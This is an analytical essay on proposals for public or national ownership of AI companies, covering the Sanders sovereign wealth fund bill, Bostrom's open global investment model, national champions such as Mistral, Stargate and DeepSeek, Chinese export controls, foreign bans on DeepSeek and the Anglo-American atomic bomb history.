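The senator introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned pool of investments, such as Norway's oil fund. The act would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on companies with more than $200 million in annual sales from AI services, AI computing or advanced robotics. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that these shares would have to be new. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury, giving it half the company and halving every existing investor's percentage. Whenever the company issued more shares, it would also have to issue an equal number to the Treasury, keeping the public's stake at 50%.

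Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list that Congress supplied, and the Senate would confirm them. The commissioners would hold all the votes attached to the shares and choose representatives for each company's board. Companies with other businesses would have to separate those businesses from their AI operations within 90 days, so the tax would not give the public half of an unrelated business such as a search engine.

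The fund could pay out 5% of its average market value each year, but it could not sell its shares or bail out an AI company. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the senator expects the money to come from dividends, while acknowledging that many AI companies make no profit. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the fund's half would be worth $426 billion and would have to receive about $21 billion a year in dividends. Other shareholders would receive the same dividends, so OpenAI would need to pay out nearly $43 billion in total. OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026 in internal documents, according to Lichtenberg's article. The $1,000 payments therefore depend on the companies becoming far more profitable.

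President Trump raised a similar idea on 5 June, when he told reporters that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and make Americans partners in "this revolution". Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) quotes him as saying five days later that he would soon meet "12 or 15 executives" about giving something back, and that "the public will become very rich". He named no percentage and did not say who would vote the shares. David Sacks, by then his former AI adviser, had warned hours before the 5 June remarks that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion".

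In early July, the Financial Times reported that Altman wanted every leading American developer to put 5% of its shares into a common fund. His model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion. The discussions had begun in 2025 but were still at a "conceptual" stage, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. Senator Sanders had a larger plan, and he told NPR in *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that Altman had been "not enthusiastic" about it when they met.

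| Proposal | Public stake | Who would control the votes | Who would benefit | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Sanders's bill | 50% of each large AI company | A federal commission | Everyone in America | Senate Finance Committee, June |
| President Trump's remarks | Unspecified | Unspecified | "The American public" | A planned meeting with executives, June |
| OpenAI's suggestion | 5% of each leading US developer | Unspecified | American citizens | "Conceptual" talks, July |

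By early December, none of these ideas seems to have become law or a signed agreement. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor for the bill and no action since it was introduced and referred to committee on the same day. Roll Call judged in June that a Republican Congress was unlikely to pass the bill, which will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027. A 5% fund might also need an act of Congress. In October, Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) still described the AI wealth fund as a circulating idea.

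OpenAI had reasons besides generosity to offer a stake. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* notes that news of the offer came days after Washington delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6. In *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or a way to win favour. Techdirt argues that the pressure came from Trump, who demanded a cut in return for leaving the companies alone. Both accounts may be partly right. Altman had raised the idea more than a year before the delay, so the delay cannot have prompted it, but it may have made an agreement more urgent.

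### Money without votes, and votes without money

A public stake can give people a share of the profits and a say in what the company does. A small stake without votes would provide only money. Senator Sanders considers that inadequate and wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no". His bill would direct the fund's board representatives to promote worker welfare, public safety and other goals, even where this "conflicts with the financial interests of the company". It would also protect them from shareholder lawsuits for doing so.

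The government could raise money through taxes and forbid dangerous conduct through regulation, without owning shares. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, argue for separating these two goals. They mention taxes on data centres' energy use or on tokens, the units of text that models process. To influence how companies behave, they want a "public option", meaning AI models that public institutions build and run in competition with private ones. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model. It is less capable than the leading American models, but its developers disclose far more about how they made it.

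Their main objection to public shareholding is that it would give the government an owner's interest in the companies it regulates. If the fund held shares in Nvidia, its managers would want the chipmaker to sell as many chips as possible. Officials would have a reason to relax rules and suppress competitors, so the companies might gain more influence over the government than it gained over them.

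The larger the government's stake, the more serious this conflict would be. Suppose regulators were considering a delay to an OpenAI model that would reduce the company's value by 10%. A government with 5% of OpenAI would lose about $4 billion, which is small beside the federal budget, while a government with 50% would lose about $43 billion. Annual payments would make the fund popular, but voters who depended on them might blame the regulator for the loss and come to oppose strict regulation.

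Sanders and Schneier cite Norway, where they think the state's dependence on oil companies has inhibited action on the climate. But Norway also collects a lot of tax from oil, so its shareholdings may not be the cause. The token tax they propose has a milder version of the same problem, because a government that relied on it would lose revenue whenever it restricted the use of AI. Still, a tax on the whole industry gives officials less reason to favour one company than shares in that company would.

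The American Action Forum, which opposes the bill, worries about the opposite failure, in which political appointees neglect the business to pursue the administration's agenda and suppliers compete for good relations with the White House. The recent dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic makes this easy to imagine, since under the bill the president who called Anthropic "woke" would have nominated the commissioners voting half its shares. The Forum also doubts that representatives with the same goals could sit on every major company's board without coordinating the companies, although the bill forbids it. American law generally bars one person from serving on the boards of two competitors to prevent such coordination.

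A passive stake gives officials a reason to want higher profits without giving them power over the company. With voting control, they could pursue safety at the expense of profit, but also any other goal they chose. People who want public ownership because they distrust the laboratories therefore have to trust whoever will appoint the commissioners, including future presidents.

### The cases for and against nationalization

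In June Schneier and Sanders thought taxes and a public option would work better than partial ownership, though they did not oppose it outright. In August they favoured full ownership for laboratories that failed. These positions are more consistent than they seem, because a government that owns half of a profitable company benefits from a higher share price, whereas an agency has no share price to protect.

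Their August proposal starts from doubts about whether frontier AI can make money. Training a model is expensive, and within months a newer one makes it obsolete. The best models are similar, which keeps prices low, and open models that anyone can run are only a few months behind. If investors concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic would never earn enough, the companies could collapse even though many people found their products useful.

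The government would then split each company in two. Public research institutions like the national laboratories would develop the models, and local or regional utilities would run the computers at regulated prices. Congress would supervise the work. Researchers would earn civil-service salaries, and executives and investors would receive no special payout. The institutions would try to make AI useful to society and would stop pursuing AGI.

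An advantage of this plan is that the government would wait until the companies are cheap. But skilled staff might still leave, as jhallard expects them to do under government control. Schneier and Sanders accept that some would go, which is reasonable if the aim is an adequate public service but a serious problem if the government wants the best model. The plan also depends on the companies failing, which is far from certain. In June 2026 Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter, with annualized revenue approaching $47 billion, while OpenAI still expected large losses.

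Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, opposes every version of these ideas, from full state ownership to equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. He thinks they all assume that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He sees markets as a way to discover which products and business models work. If the government owned part of the industry, he argues, officials would have to decide which companies to support, which technical approaches to develop and which uses were socially acceptable. He also fears for free speech, because AI systems increasingly handle information. He would address public concerns through broad taxes and general regulations instead.

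Thierer's argument is strongest against the senator's bill, which would put federal representatives on the boards of competing companies. It is weaker against a 5% stake without votes, because the stake's managers would not choose technologies or customers. He could still reply that a small stake makes a larger one easier. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that the Trump administration already has stakes in about 20 companies. The 9.9% of Intel the administration took in August 2025 had risen almost 400% in value by July 2026, which may encourage officials to buy more.

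Thierer, Schneier and Nathan Sanders disagree about how far markets should shape AI, but all three prefer taxes to government shareholdings in successful companies. Amodei has also suggested that taxes could pay for income support if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers. However, the "everyone" who benefits from taxes would be just as narrow a group as under a wealth fund, because the US government would still decide how to spend the money.

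### Letting the whole world buy shares

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2020 that everyone alive should share in the gains from superintelligence, has proposed a way to widen ownership without a world government. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes one or more companies that would build AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments almost everywhere. The state hosting a company would regulate it but promise not to seize it. Bostrom presents this as a temporary arrangement for the years before superintelligence arrives.

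In the single-company version, the host could subsidise the chosen company, restrict its rivals' access to chips and let it buy those rivals. In the version with several companies, which is closer to the present situation, the companies would keep competing. The paper takes no position on which version is better.

Different shares could carry different voting rights. In one illustration, anyone could buy class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares, with ten votes each, and class C shares, with 1,000 votes each, might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI. Founders might receive some class C shares. Even rival governments could invest, up to a limit such as 20% for any one country. Ideally, charities devoted to humanity as a whole would hold a significant portion of the shares.

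OpenAI already resembles this model in some respects, since the Foundation owns about a quarter of the company and foreign state funds are among its investors. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, which would bring both companies closer to the model.

Investors need some protection against expropriation, meaning a government's seizure of private property. Bostrom suggests measures that work in different ways:

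- The host's leaders would repeatedly promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell, and would put those promises into laws and treaties where possible.
- The company would keep some data centres, model weights and other intellectual property abroad, so that a seizure at home would not capture everything.
- Foreign governments could hold cryptographic keys to the company's data centres, which would shut down unless enough of those governments regularly sent a signal.
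- Wealthy and influential people, in the host state and elsewhere, would own shares and so have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

The third measure would give foreign governments a collective veto. If two-thirds of them had to act together to stop the computers, no single rival could sabotage the project. The United States seems unlikely to agree to this, because it would let other countries disable an American industry in a crisis.

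The model also creates what Bostrom calls a "dual veto". Either the company or the host government can stop a product from being developed or sold. In a nationalized project, the same officials would hold both vetoes. The dual veto should therefore make it harder for a small group to use AGI to take power.

Anthropic's experience shows how fragile the company's half of that veto can be. It refused two military uses of Claude, and the Pentagon threatened to compel it and then excluded it. The veto would be secure only if the government gave up such threats. Yet the paper says that very rapid progress might require an "unusually close coupling" between company and government, perhaps with officials working inside the company. Closer ties would make the company's refusal less independent. Competition also weakens the company's veto, because a rival could supply whatever one company declined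 to build.

Shares could reassure foreign states better than a charter can, since shareholders receive a legal claim before AGI exists. Bostrom doesn't expect shareholding to make America's rivals abandon their own projects. The host might still refuse to export its best models, and no dividend would compensate a state for falling behind militarily. But owning shares might make a rival's programme less urgent, and could matter more if everyone came to see racing as extremely dangerous.

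### Whether shareholding would be fairer

Bostrom argues that this arrangement would be more equal than an American government project, even though rich people own most shares. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people, so an American project would exclude the rest from ownership and influence.

The comparison uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction p of the world's people have equal stakes and everyone else has none, the Gini coefficient is 1 − p. For an American project, p is 0.042, so the coefficient is about 0.96. The coefficient for global wealth is about 0.89. Bostrom estimates about 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership, because shares are more concentrated than wealth overall. On these numbers, open investment is slightly more equal than an American project.

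The gap is small, and the figure for share ownership is an informed guess. If a fraction f of people own shares, and the Gini coefficient among those owners is g, the coefficient for the whole world is:

G = 1 − f(1 − g)

Suppose that g is 0.8. If one person in five owns shares, G is 0.96, and the advantage over an American project disappears. If pension funds and other indirect holdings raise the proportion to two in five, G falls to 0.92. These figures are invented, but they show that the result depends on how many people own shares and how unequal their holdings are. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the country's publicly traded shares, so g is unlikely to be low.

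The figure for the American project generously assumes that every citizen would have an equal stake and equal influence. Senator Sanders's fund would come close to an equal stake, because everyone would receive the same payment, but seven commissioners would cast the votes, so influence would not be equal. A secret military project would be much less equal, so the assumption makes nationalization look better than it might be.

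Open investment has a similar problem because shares can carry unequal votes. If 1% of a company's shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one each, the holders of that 1% would have about 91% of the votes. Profits could then spread around the world while a few founders kept control. Bostrom would like both profits and control to be widely distributed, but nothing in the model guarantees it.

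The Gini coefficient also does not show who gains. Moving from an American project to open investment would help a wealthy investor in Germany and hurt a poor family in Ohio, while a farmer in Malawi without savings would own nothing under either arrangement. Bostrom replies that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people too poor to invest, and that states could tax the profits and spend them on everyone. But the governments of the poorest countries have the least money to buy shares, and most of the tax on the company's profits would go to the country that hosts it.

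Citizens would receive their stake in the senator's fund for free, whereas foreign investors would have to buy theirs. If the price already reflected the expected profits from AGI, founders and early investors would have most of the gains, and new shareholders would gain only to the extent that AGI proved more valuable than the market had predicted. Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, reports the computer scientist Wei Dai's related objection that the model rewards founders and early investors for increasing the risk of a catastrophe. Bostrom answered that existing law does not tax people for creating such risks and that punishing them afterwards might be wrong. He would accept higher taxes, though not ones approaching 100%.

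### Whether the host would keep its promise

A government that has promised not to seize an AI company may change its mind when the company becomes extremely valuable. Algon objects that even the United States may be unable to make such a promise credible. Bostrom replies that this affects how likely the model is to be adopted but doesn't make it less desirable. He adds that investors still want American financial assets such as government bonds, which suggests they expect the country to honour its commitments.

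The first part of that reply is a large concession, because the model's main attraction for foreign states is a protected claim on the benefits, and that claim is worth less if the protection is doubtful. The comparison with bonds also has limits. The United States repays its debts partly because it will need to borrow again, and a government with a decisive lead in AGI might need foreign investors much less. Seizing an AGI company might also bring a military advantage, unlike seizing a bondholder's money.

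Bostrom recognises that AGI companies could be more vulnerable than defence contractors, which protect themselves by lobbying and by spreading jobs across politically important districts. An AGI company might employ few people, make enormous profits and be blamed for unemployment. Its influential shareholders are supposed to counter the political pressure. American shareholders could do this, but investors in Singapore or Abu Dhabi can't vote in congressional elections, and a politician might find their share of the profits an easy target.

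Senator Sanders's bill is an early test of these pledges, because it would halve every foreign investor's percentage stake in OpenAI to pay Americans. The bill did not advance, which is some comfort to those investors. But the bill was introduced a year after Bostrom's paper, before any company had built AGI or made the profits that would most tempt a government.

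## What a national champion gains from its government and gives up

A government can tie an AI company to the nation without owning any of its shares. In *AI Nationalism*, published in June 2018, the British technology investor Ian Hogarth predicted that machine learning would become so important to economies and armies that governments would protect their leading AI companies, block foreign takeovers and compete for researchers. His main example was DeepMind, a British company that Google had bought for £400 million in 2014, two years before DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go.

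Hogarth doubted that Britain was better off for the sale of DeepMind. He accepted that the company would have struggled alone, because it had no revenue and would have needed to raise nearly half a billion dollars by 2018. But he asked whether the government should have blocked the deal, or should even buy the laboratory back. Neither main party showed much interest. Conservative MPs brought up British Leyland, a carmaker that the state rescued in the 1970s with poor results, while Labour's leaders cared more about nationalizing railways and water.

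Britain strengthened its powers over takeovers in January 2022. Buyers of companies in 17 sensitive fields, including AI, must now notify the government, which can block the sale. Yet two of the companies that Hogarth listed as promising and still independent were sold to foreign buyers in 2024. Japan's SoftBank bought Graphcore, which designs AI chips, and the American firm Thoma Bravo bought Darktrace, a cybersecurity company. The government allowed both sales, and its power to block a takeover does not provide the money that a company hoped to get from its buyer.

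### The terms of the exchange

A company that wants to be a national champion offers its government prestige, jobs, military security or independence from foreign suppliers. In return, the government can provide money, contracts, electricity, lighter rules and diplomatic support. Unlike a state-run project, the company keeps its private owners, but it and the government come to depend on each other. Once a president has praised the company abroad and the army uses its software, selling the company to foreigners would be embarrassing and possibly dangerous. The government then has a reason to limit who may own the company, what it may sell, what its researchers may publish and where they may travel.

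Hogarth listed nine things a state can do to advance its interests in AI, roughly from most to least common. The first five mostly help companies: funding research, setting favourable standards, subsidising venture capital, investing directly and becoming a customer. The last four restrict companies by blocking foreign takeovers, foreign investment and foreign partnerships, and finally by nationalizing them. He expected governments to use these restrictions much more in the following years.

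Restrictions tend to come later because the company's bargaining position changes. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described a similar shift, which became known as the "obsolescing bargain". Governments offered foreign mining companies generous terms, then demanded more once the companies had dug mines that they could not take away. A laboratory can move its researchers and models abroad much more easily than a mining company can move a mine, so a government that wants to keep them may impose travel bans and export controls.

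Companies can also use their importance against the government. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 US Senate hearing suggested a reply to calls to break up Facebook: "US tech companies key asset for America, break up strengthens Chinese companies." Hogarth expected this argument to protect Google and Amazon from antitrust action in the US, but the Justice Department sued Google in 2020 and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023.

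### Mistral and the French government

Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral AI in Paris in 2023, and within months the company got some of its most valuable help from France. The European Union was then finishing the AI Act, its main law on AI, and the European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral had lobbied against strict rules for such models, arguing that the law should regulate how people use AI and that young European companies could not bear the same regulatory burden as large American ones. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and held shares in it.

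The final agreement, in December, kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest for models trained with the most computing power. It also exempted many openly released models from some paperwork. France got part of what it wanted. It is hard to tell how much Mistral contributed, because Germany had its own AI company to protect, Aleph Alpha, and President Emmanuel Macron had wider worries about European competitiveness.

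In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and began offering Mistral's models to its cloud customers. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled because they had heard so much about European independence during the negotiations. The investment was small, but France had spent diplomatic effort on Mistral's behalf and, as far as anyone knows, had not asked it to promise to stay independent.

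France has also helped in more ordinary ways. In February 2025 Macron urged television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot rather than ChatGPT, and in January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement to use the company's technology. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) describes Mistral as the president's standard-bearer for French innovation.

Much of Mistral's funding comes from outside France. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, provided €1.3 billion of Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round. A year later Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. South Korea's Samsung led that round. Public money came from Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, from Luxembourg and from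 the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission launched with private investors. American investors included Nvidia and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Boero (2026), in *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?*, asked who was really paying for the "champion français". France has required government approval for foreign takeovers of AI companies since 2018, but it has let foreigners buy minority stakes in Mistral. If it kept them out, the government would have to find a great deal of money itself or accept a weaker champion, because OpenAI's March 2026 funding round was more than 30 times as large as Mistral's.

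Mistral's declared beneficiary also makes it easier for the company to accept foreign money. Mistral promises any organisation, in France or abroad, control over its data, models, computing power and finished systems. A bank in Seoul can want that independence as much as a ministry in Paris does. Mistral would have found it harder to attract Samsung if it had promised to serve France.

### Stargate and the case for American leadership

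OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office. They planned to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, the software company Oracle and Abu Dhabi's MGX, so the US government was not funding it. Trump hosted the launch and promised emergency declarations to help the companies generate electricity.

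SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, told Trump, "We wouldn't have decided to do this unless you won." But Maginative's *SoftBank, OpenAI, and Oracle Launch $500 Billion AI Infrastructure Initiative* also reported that construction had already begun in Abilene, Texas. Son had an obvious reason to flatter a new president who could help with permits and power, so his remark is weak evidence that the election caused the investment.

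OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) says the same data centres would "secure American leadership in AI", protect the United States and its allies, enrich the entire world and bring closer an AGI that benefits "all of humanity". In 2024, Altman had linked national and universal benefits by arguing that people everywhere would be better off if democracies led in AI, with the United States in front.

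In May, OpenAI (2025) described democratic AI as AI that protects democratic principles, including by letting people choose how they use AI, supporting free competition, and preventing governments from using AI to "amass control". It called a close partnership with the US government the best way to advance these aims. A month later, OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) used the defence of democracy to argue for building American power stations, noting that China had approved ten new nuclear reactors the previous year.

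The argument's weak point is that these principles concern how people and governments use AI, while American leadership concerns who builds it and where. An American lead would not stop the US government from using AI to amass control, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance suggests. The lead could still be worth having if the alternative were much worse, but that depends on a comparison between two governments, which foreign countries may judge differently.

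OpenAI's choice of partners raises a similar problem. *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents the United Arab Emirates as the first partner in a programme for foreign governments that OpenAI says is "rooted in democratic values". The country is a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties. The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* criticises OpenAI for trying to present a product as an upholder of democracy. Washington has a good reason to want the deal if the Emirates would otherwise buy from China, but that reason has little to do with how the country is governed.

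OpenAI offers partner countries local data centres and a version of ChatGPT for their citizens, and expects them to invest in Stargate in return. Its security principles for the programme include keeping "the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America". The company calls the result "sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government". Yew and colleagues warned about vendors defining sovereignty on their own terms, as OpenAI does here.

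American laboratories have paid for this relationship mainly by losing some control over releases, as Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026.

### DeepSeek's unsought promotion

DeepSeek, which published its models for anyone to download, released R1 in January 2025. The model appeared to match leading American systems with far less computing power. Within a month, President Xi Jinping invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and other entrepreneurs to a meeting in Beijing, although the company had not campaigned to be China's champion. NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports* reported that Xi's administration had called the company a "national treasure".

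The restrictions became public in March 2025. Employees working on AI models had to surrender their passports and could no longer travel freely. Officials in Zhejiang, where Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, is based, began screening potential investors before they could meet the company's managers. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* described it as unclear whether the company or the state had ordered the travel limits. Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* attributed them to the Chinese government, though it reported that High-Flyer held the passports.

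By May 2026 China had extended similar travel limits to other private companies, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, which cited Bloomberg. Officials feared that researchers would leak secrets, that American companies would buy valuable technology, or that the United States would detain executives to gain leverage. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* reported that officials chose whom to restrict by the importance of their work to the country as well as by seniority.

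Beijing restricted investment as well as people. In April 2026 several agencies told leading companies, including Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance, not to accept American investment without permission. China also blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Hogarth had wanted Britain to consider such a veto for DeepMind.

France and China have therefore placed very different restrictions on their champions. France guards against foreign control of Mistral but welcomes foreign capital, while China restricts both capital and travel. The companies' declarations do not explain the difference, because Mistral advertises its European loyalty and DeepSeek names no beneficiary. China imposed its controls after DeepSeek's technical success and then extended them to DeepSeek's most capable competitors. The controls also have drawbacks for China. The Next Web points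 out that travel bans that no court reviews make it harder for Chinese scientists to work with foreigners, and some researchers may prefer jobs that let them keep their passports.

### What Chinese companies may share

On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports, along with 17 in solar power and biomedicine. Companies would need a licence to export those classed as restricted and could not export those classed as prohibited. The proposed prohibitions include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents used in defence or essential government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

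AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft controls would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A bank in Jakarta could keep using a restricted Alibaba model over the internet, but Alibaba might need a licence to install the same model in the bank's own data centre.

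Technology that is already public, through academic papers or open-source releases, would be exempt, partly because nobody can recall a file that people all over the world have downloaded. American export rules also generally exempt published technology. The exemption would protect foreigners' use of the models DeepSeek has already released, but it would not guarantee that DeepSeek could release its next one. The commerce ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which implies that some new releases would still need permission.

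That gives companies a reason to publish early, before officials decide that a technology is sensitive. It might also lead officials to inspect models before release, since controls have little effect afterwards. Either way, the state would gain a say in the decision to publish models, which has done most to make DeepSeek popular abroad.

The ministry said it wanted partly to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself, and that it expected most AI technology to remain freely exportable. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) described the revision as routine and not directed at any country. The text fits these official reasons fairly well because it exempts online services, which a government that mainly wanted to deny AI to foreigners would have restricted too. The exemption may not last, since Reuters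 had reported in July that officials had discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, but companies had to register certain transfers from the day it appeared. The reported rules do not depend on whom a company says it serves, so a Chinese laboratory that offered its models to all of humanity would need the same licence as one that offered them only to China's allies.

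### What the label costs abroad

Governments have restricted DeepSeek far more than any other company's chatbot, and their stated reasons vary.

| Government | Date | What it restricted | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | January 2025 | Use on state devices | Data-harvesting and espionage by the Chinese Communist Party |
| Australia | February 2025 | Use on federal systems and devices | Extensive data collection, and orders that might bypass the courts |
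| South Korea | February 2025 | Use on government computers | Data collection and possible leaks |
| New York | February 2025 | Use of the app on state devices and networks | Foreign surveillance and censorship |
| United States | July 2026, made public in October | DeepSeek's products, and others built on its models, in civilian agencies | Transfer of data to China, intelligence gathering and possible malware |

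Concern about data is the most common reason for restricting DeepSeek. InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* quotes the Australian direction as describing an "unacceptable level of security risk". The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) gives similar grounds for South Korea's limits. Officials worried that China's government could demand the data DeepSeek collects. The collection alone did not cause alarm, because American chatbots also collect a lot of data.

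Regulators can ban an AI service under ordinary data-protection law without judging the company's home state. Italy's regulator blocked DeepSeek in January 2025 after the company said European law did not apply to it. The same regulator had temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, also over personal data.

American officials' concerns went beyond data. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas spoke of stopping the Communist Party from infiltrating critical infrastructure, as quoted in Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The federal order removes even third-party products built on DeepSeek's published models, which anyone can run on their own computers without sending anything to China. A rule about data alone could have spared products that use the models this way. The Department of Homeland Security's warning that the models "may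 contain malware", reported in The Express Tribune's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026), could justify the wider ban, since it presents the software's Chinese origin as a risk wherever the software runs.

Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, called his government's approach "country-agnostic", according to SBS's *Chinese AI app DeepSeek banned on all Australian government devices*. Australia's ban on the Russian security company Kaspersky later that month partly supports this description. But Canberra distrusts both Russia and China, and the direction concerned the possibility that a company might have to obey its government.

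These governments shared a concern about the Chinese state's power to compel DeepSeek, a privately owned company. None cited its mission or objected to its shareholders. Mistral has much closer public ties to the French government than DeepSeek has to China's, including a state shareholder and a presidential endorsement, yet no government seems to have banned it for being French. Being a national champion is therefore not enough to provoke a ban.

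China's treatment of DeepSeek may have added to foreign suspicion. The passport controls and investor screening are evidence that a company could not easily refuse its government, whatever its founder intends. But the Australian, South Korean and first American bans came before the controls were reported, so the controls cannot have caused those bans.

DeepSeek's losses have been limited so far, since the government business it lost might have been hard to win anyway. The federal order does not stop private companies or individuals in the United States from using DeepSeek, and Chinese models have gained customers abroad because they are cheap and improving. The order rests on the same 2018 supply-chain act that the Pentagon used to exclude Anthropic, so an American laboratory can also lose government business for refusing its own government's terms.

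### The case for champions

Hogarth saw support for national champions as a temporary policy. He called it "AI Patriotism", after George Orwell's distinction between patriotism, which defends a way of life, and nationalism, which seeks power over others. He hoped that AI would become a global public good under a nonprofit organisation representing all countries, and thought in 2018 that OpenAI was a step towards such an organisation. But he expected smaller countries to have little influence over this arrangement unless they had something of their own to contribute.

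The economic argument is that a country without AI companies could lose much of its tax base. Hogarth quotes the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who predicted that most countries would be unable to tax the very profitable companies in America and China. They would then have to accept support from one of those two countries in exchange for letting its companies profit from their citizens. A champion keeps some profits, researchers and technical knowledge at home and gives the government an alternative if a foreign supplier raises its prices or withdraws.

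The withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 strengthened the second point. A French company that had downloaded one of Mistral's openly released models could have kept using it during any such interruption. Even a weaker domestic model can improve a government's position in negotiations, as long as foreign suppliers believe the country could manage with it.

A national champion now costs far more to build, however. Hogarth thought that Germany, Singapore, Britain or Canada could compete with the superpowers because the leading companies' spending on computing power was still small compared with a government's budget. To show how far public investment might go, he imagined Britain spending close to its annual defence budget, then £45 billion, on AI. OpenAI raised about twice that amount from investors in a single funding round in March 2026.

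A national champion's interests can also conflict with those of the public that helps fund it. The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) argues that claims to advance the public good need scrutiny when governments spend public funds on AI and promote its rapid use in sensitive social services. Mistral, for example, lobbied for lighter rules on AI models. Such rules may have helped the French company grow, but French citizens were among the people the stricter rules would have protected. A government can reduce this conflict by attaching conditions to its help, such as a veto over a sale or a duty to keep serving public institutions. It has the most power to do so early, when the company needs the money.

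Hogarth also warned that state support for champions could feed an arms race and bring AGI sooner. An independent DeepMind might have given Britain more influence over international rules, and South Korea or Canada could make the same argument for a company of its own. But each government that acted on that argument would add another well-funded competitor, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more competitors usually raise the risk of disaster. Hogarth therefore wanted countries to invest at the same time in organisations with an international purpose.

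## Government-run projects and how excluded states answer them

A government that considers a technology too important for private companies can run the project itself, for its own nation's benefit. The United States did this with the atomic bomb. Britain, its wartime partner, and the Soviet Union, its later rival, then built their own bombs. People who want an American AGI programme often take the Manhattan Project as their model.

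### How Britain lost its share of the bomb

Britain was the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb. In 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out that a moderate amount of enriched uranium would make an extremely powerful explosive, and by September 1941 Winston Churchill and his military chiefs had approved a weapon. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, President Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, but the British thought they were ahead and showed no enthusiasm. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had already warned against leaving the work to the Americans, saying that however much he trusted a neighbour, he was "very much averse" to putting himself "completely at his mercy".

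A year later Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant, while the American programme had grown into the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves. The Americans now had little reason to admit British scientists. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 let them in as junior partners, and each country promised not to use the bomb without the other's consent. But *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, shows that the bargain was limited. The two countries would share information about large plants only where that helped finish the bomb quickly, and the American president would decide what commercial benefits Britain received after the war.

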